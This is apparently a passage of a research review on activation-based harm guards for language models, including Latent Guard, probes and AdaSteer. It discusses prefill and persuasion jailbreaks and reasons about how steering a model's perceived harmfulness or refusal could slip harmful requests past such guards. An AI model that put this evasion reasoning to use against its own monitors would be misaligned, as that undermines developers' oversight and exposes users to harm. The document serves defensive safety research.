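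The comparison somewhat favours Latent Guard because its averages could include other prompts from XSTest and SORRY-Bench, which also supplied some of the test questions. The test also had no harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, so we can't tell how much of the 100% on templates comes from detecting the harmful request rather than the template's unusual text.

### Results on unfamiliar data

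Latent Guard did worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages to chatbots. The last column averages the two accuracies, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Guard | Safe inputs passed | Unsafe inputs caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.6% | 47.2% | 69.9% |
| Latent Guard on Qwen2 | 80.1% | 34.0% | 57.1% |
| Latent Guard on Llama 3 | 83.5% | 31.7% | 57.6% |
| Latent Guard on Llama 2 | 35.3% | 72.7% | 54.0% |

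The Llama 2 version caught the most unsafe messages, but it also flagged nearly two thirds of the safe ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's guard generalizes better because its harmfulness directions vary less between categories. The ToxicChat results don't support this, since the guard seems to have flagged more messages of both kinds.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the guard on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, where the Qwen2 version detected only 20.0% to 50.9% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. They then added a few examples from this dataset to the harmful average, such as 50 texts with sexual content. Detection rose to between 83.3% and 94.7%, and the guard beat Llama Guard in most categories.

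They reported no results on safe texts from this dataset, so some of the gain could come from the guard flagging more texts of any kind. There is some reason to suspect this, because detection of self-harm content rose from 50.9% to 92.1%, which is surprising if the added examples were all sexual. Many texts in the dataset are not clear instructions, and the new examples may have taught the guard to recognize that style as well as harm.

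### Whether probes detect harm or surface cues

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that this problem affects harm-detection probes in general. They trained each probe to classify prompts from the last token's activation in the last layer, using one harmful and one harmless collection. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections but often failed on other collections. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B trained on harmful questions from BeaverTailsEval caught 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Using larger models didn't help. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B caught 0.4% of AdvBench.

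The training data probably explains much of this. That last probe learned to separate the harmful questions in ForbiddenQuestions from the harmless prompts in Alpaca, which are mostly instructions. It could have done well by distinguishing questions from instructions, and AdvBench consists of instructions.

Wang and colleagues then tested directly whether the probes relied on surface cues. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, correctly labelled only 20.6% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them to remove the original sentence patterns, accuracy rose to 96.0%. Other probes flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions, which contain words such as "kill".

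A classifier that only counts words and short phrases also nearly matched the probes on familiar data. This shows that the collections are easy to tell apart by wording, but not that the probes relied on wording. The bread experiment is better evidence because it changes the content and keeps the pattern.

The criticism applies less directly to Latent Guard, which uses a different token and averages over all layers. A probe can also fail even when the model represents harm, because it learns whatever most easily separates the two collections it is trained on. But Latent Guard's averages come from a similarly narrow set of prompts, and its results on ToxicChat look like the same kind of failure.

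A probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* relied less on alarming words. Trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, it flagged only 12% of the harmless XSTest questions. Its average score on AdvBench prompts was 0.98 whether or not they contained words from a fixed list of triggers.

However, the probe gave harmful XSTest questions an average score of only 0.49. Adding a second harmful collection to its training data raised that score to 0.89, but false alarms on the harmless questions rose from 12% to 64%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.78, so the probe had become more likely to flag questions in general but no better at telling harmful from harmless. The added examples may have had the same effect on Latent Guard.

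David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, partly address the problem of unfamiliar data. They follow the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, and apply the probe at the end of that instruction. The software then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the reply. They trained on several collections and tested on one left out of training, repeating this across 13 benchmarks.

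| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in AUC compared with no added text. The labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", although neither has a meaning related to harm. The improvement therefore doesn't come from asking the model about harm, which is what the reply inversion test does. David and Fomin show that probes can rank unfamiliar prompts better, but they don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself, and they don't establish what the probes rely on.

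### Reading the signal during a prefill attack

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a prefill attack that opened the answer with "Sure, here is" cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe on the last token of the prompt still flagged every harmful request, without flagging any of the harmless Alpaca instructions.

Words added to the answer come after the prompt and cannot change the prompt's activations, so the probe had exactly the same input with and without the attack. Its perfect score therefore measures how well it separates AdvBench from Alpaca, which are also the collections it was trained on. The paper acknowledges this and adds that existing input classifiers are immune to prefilling for the same reason.

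The immunity doesn't extend to attacks that change the prompt, because those can change the activations the probe uses. It also doesn't make the probe better at judging unfamiliar requests.

### Why a readable signal can be a poor control

Adding the harm direction under this attack restored up to 83% of refusals but also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Adding the direction was therefore a poor way to control the model's response, even though it separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly.

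A monitor can use the harmfulness signal as long as harmful and harmless requests have different values. Steering is less precise because it adds the same amount to both, and refusal also depends on other things. Suppose harmful requests score 5 and harmless ones score 1. A monitor that flags scores above 3 separates them perfectly. Suppose also that, under the attack, the model refuses a request only if its score exceeds a threshold that varies evenly between 6 and 12 across requests. Adding 4 raises the scores to 9 and 5, so the model refuses half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Making it refuse every harmful request requires adding at least 7, which also makes it refuse at least a third of the harmless ones.

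The location of the steering matters too. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* added the harm direction at one strength, first only to the tokens of the answer and then to the prompt as well:

| Where the direction was added | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48% | 12% |
| Prompt and answer | 58% | 40% |

Adding the direction to a harmless prompt makes the prompt itself look harmful, which probably explains many of the extra refusals. At a higher strength, steering only the answer restored 74% of refusals, but the model then refused 28% of harmless requests. Random directions of the same length restored 14% on average at the lower strength, so part of the effect isn't specific to harm. (The paper's main text says that the experiment with the 83% figure steered all positions, while its appendix says only the answer.)

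A different vector worked much better. It was the model's average activation early in the answer when it refused normally, minus the average under the attack. Adding this vector back during new attacks restored 74% of refusals on requests not used to compute it, while a random vector restored none. In a separate check on harmless requests, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%.

The paper attributes this success to using the model's full state instead of a single direction, but its vector is a difference between two averages, which is also a single direction. A simpler explanation is that this vector came from the contrast between refusing and complying, at the tokens where the attack acts, whereas the harm direction came from the contrast between two kinds of request. The result suggests that a developer can steer refusal selectively, but not with the direction best for detecting harm.

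### Adjusting the steering to the input

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that built Latent Guard) uses both a rejection direction and a harmfulness direction, with a steering strength that depends on the request. The rejection direction is the average activation for harmful requests the model refused minus the average for harmful requests it answered. The harmfulness direction compares harmless and harmful requests that the model answered. Each comparison holds the other property fixed, which avoids the usual confound between harmfulness and refusal. Both directions come from the last token of the prompt, so this harmfulness direction is not the one defined earlier.

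AdaSteer changes the activation by two vectors:

$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_{\text{reject}} + \lambda_c v_{\text{comply}}$$

The strength of the push towards refusal, $\lambda_r$, is greater for requests that lie further towards compliance along the rejection direction. The strength of the push towards compliance, $\lambda_c$, is greater for requests that look more harmless along the harmfulness direction. The researchers fitted both relationships by recording how much steering a set of example requests needed.

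In the formula as printed in the paper, $v_{\text{comply}}$ is the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the rejection direction, so both pushes act along the rejection direction. AdaSteer uses harmfulness to set the steering strength and then steers refusal. This fits the finding that the harm signal is easier to read than to use as a control.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
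|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted: original model | 44.6% | 41.4% | 30.3% |
| Attacks resisted: AdaSteer | 91.9% | 91.7% | 85.9% |
| Harmless requests answered: original model | 94.4% | 95.0% | 86.3% |
| Harmless requests answered: AdaSteer | 97.9% | 91.1% | 92.8% |
| Harmless requests answered: AdaSteer without the push towards compliance | 74.4% | 79.6% | 90.2% |

The first two rows average seven types of attack. For the original Llama, the paper prints an average of 38.1%, but its seven separate results average 44.6%. AdaSteer more than doubled every model's resistance to attacks, and only Qwen answered fewer harmless requests than before. Without the push towards compliance, resistance stayed about the same or rose, but the models refused more harmless requests. Reading harmfulness therefore mainly helps AdaSteer avoid over-refusal.

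If a jailbreak made a harmful request look harmless, AdaSteer would steer the model more strongly towards compliance and could end up helping the attacker. In Llama, all seven attacks were on the harmful side on average, and the tests included no attack designed to fool AdaSteer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues tuned the method using a small separate set of jailbreaks, so it could perform worse on wholly new kinds of attack.

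### How the steering target affects a guard

Someone who can steer a model may suppress either refusal or perceived harmfulness, and a guard such as Latent Guard should respond differently to each. What follows is inferred from the geometry and related experiments and has not been measured.

Let $\hat w$ be a unit vector along the harmfulness direction that a guard uses, and $\hat r$ one along the refusal direction. Ablating refusal changes the harmfulness reading by

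$$\hat w \cdot h' - \hat w \cdot h = -(\hat w \cdot \hat r)(\hat r \cdot h)$$

Suppose the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is 0.1, as in Llama 2, and a request has a harmfulness component of 6 and a refusal component of 5. Removing the refusal component lowers the harmfulness reading only to 5.5, so the guard would probably still flag the request. Subtracting 5 along the harmfulness direction would lower the reading to 1, and the guard might let the request through.

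Zhao and colleagues' guard, which reads the harmfulness signal, caught every template attack on the Llama models, where these attacks mainly suppress refusal. It missed more than half of the persuasion attacks on Llama 2, which can make a request seem less harmful to the model. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests leaves the signal largely intact. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning differ from steering, but these results make it more plausible that the guard would withstand steering of refusal better than steering of perceived harmfulness.

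Latent Guard would fail in a model whose harmfulness and refusal directions overlap strongly, because ablating refusal would also lower the harmfulness score. The layer at which steering starts also matters, because Latent Guard averages over every layer and steering at layer 11 cannot affect layers 1 to 10. Suppose a request scores 0.2 at each of 30 layers. If steering lowers the score to −0.05 from layer 11 onwards, the average is still about 0.03 and the guard flags the request. If steering lowers it to −0.15, the average is about −0.03 and the request passes. A guard that used only layers 1 to 10 would still work if those layers already separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

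Evading the guard may also make the attack less effective. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing only the recognition of harm produced far fewer harmful answers than suppressing refusal. An attacker could try to suppress both, lowering perceived harmfulness to get the request past the guard and suppressing refusal to make the model more likely to answer.

### Who controls the guard

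All of this matters only if the attacker can change the model but not the guard.

| Situation | Attacker can steer the model | Attacker can remove the guard |
|---|---|---|
| User sends prompts to a hosted model | No | No |
| User runs the weights on their own hardware | Yes | Yes |
| Host runs an edited model that someone else supplied | Yes, in advance | No |

A host that reads a model's activations can block a request before the model answers. The user can respond only by changing the text, so the main concern is persuasion and other attacks that lower perceived harmfulness through wording.

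A user who runs the weights can leave out both Latent Guard, which is a calculation on the model's activations, and AdaSteer, which is also added at run time. This user has no need to deceive the guard, so the choice of steering target affects only what the model answers.

Whether an edit targets refusal or perceived harmfulness matters most when a host puts its own guard on a model that someone else has edited. For example, a company might download a copy with steering written into the weights, or a platform might run models that its customers have modified. The guard might still catch harmful requests if the edit removed only refusal, but a guard that used the original model's averages could miss them if the edit lowered perceived harmfulness.

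The host could recompute the averages on the edited model. If the edit subtracts the same vector from every request, both averages move by the same amount, so the new averages should still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Ablation removes the component, but Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest that enough information about harm would remain for a new probe to use. The host could also run the guard on an unedited copy of the model, but it would then have to process every request twice.
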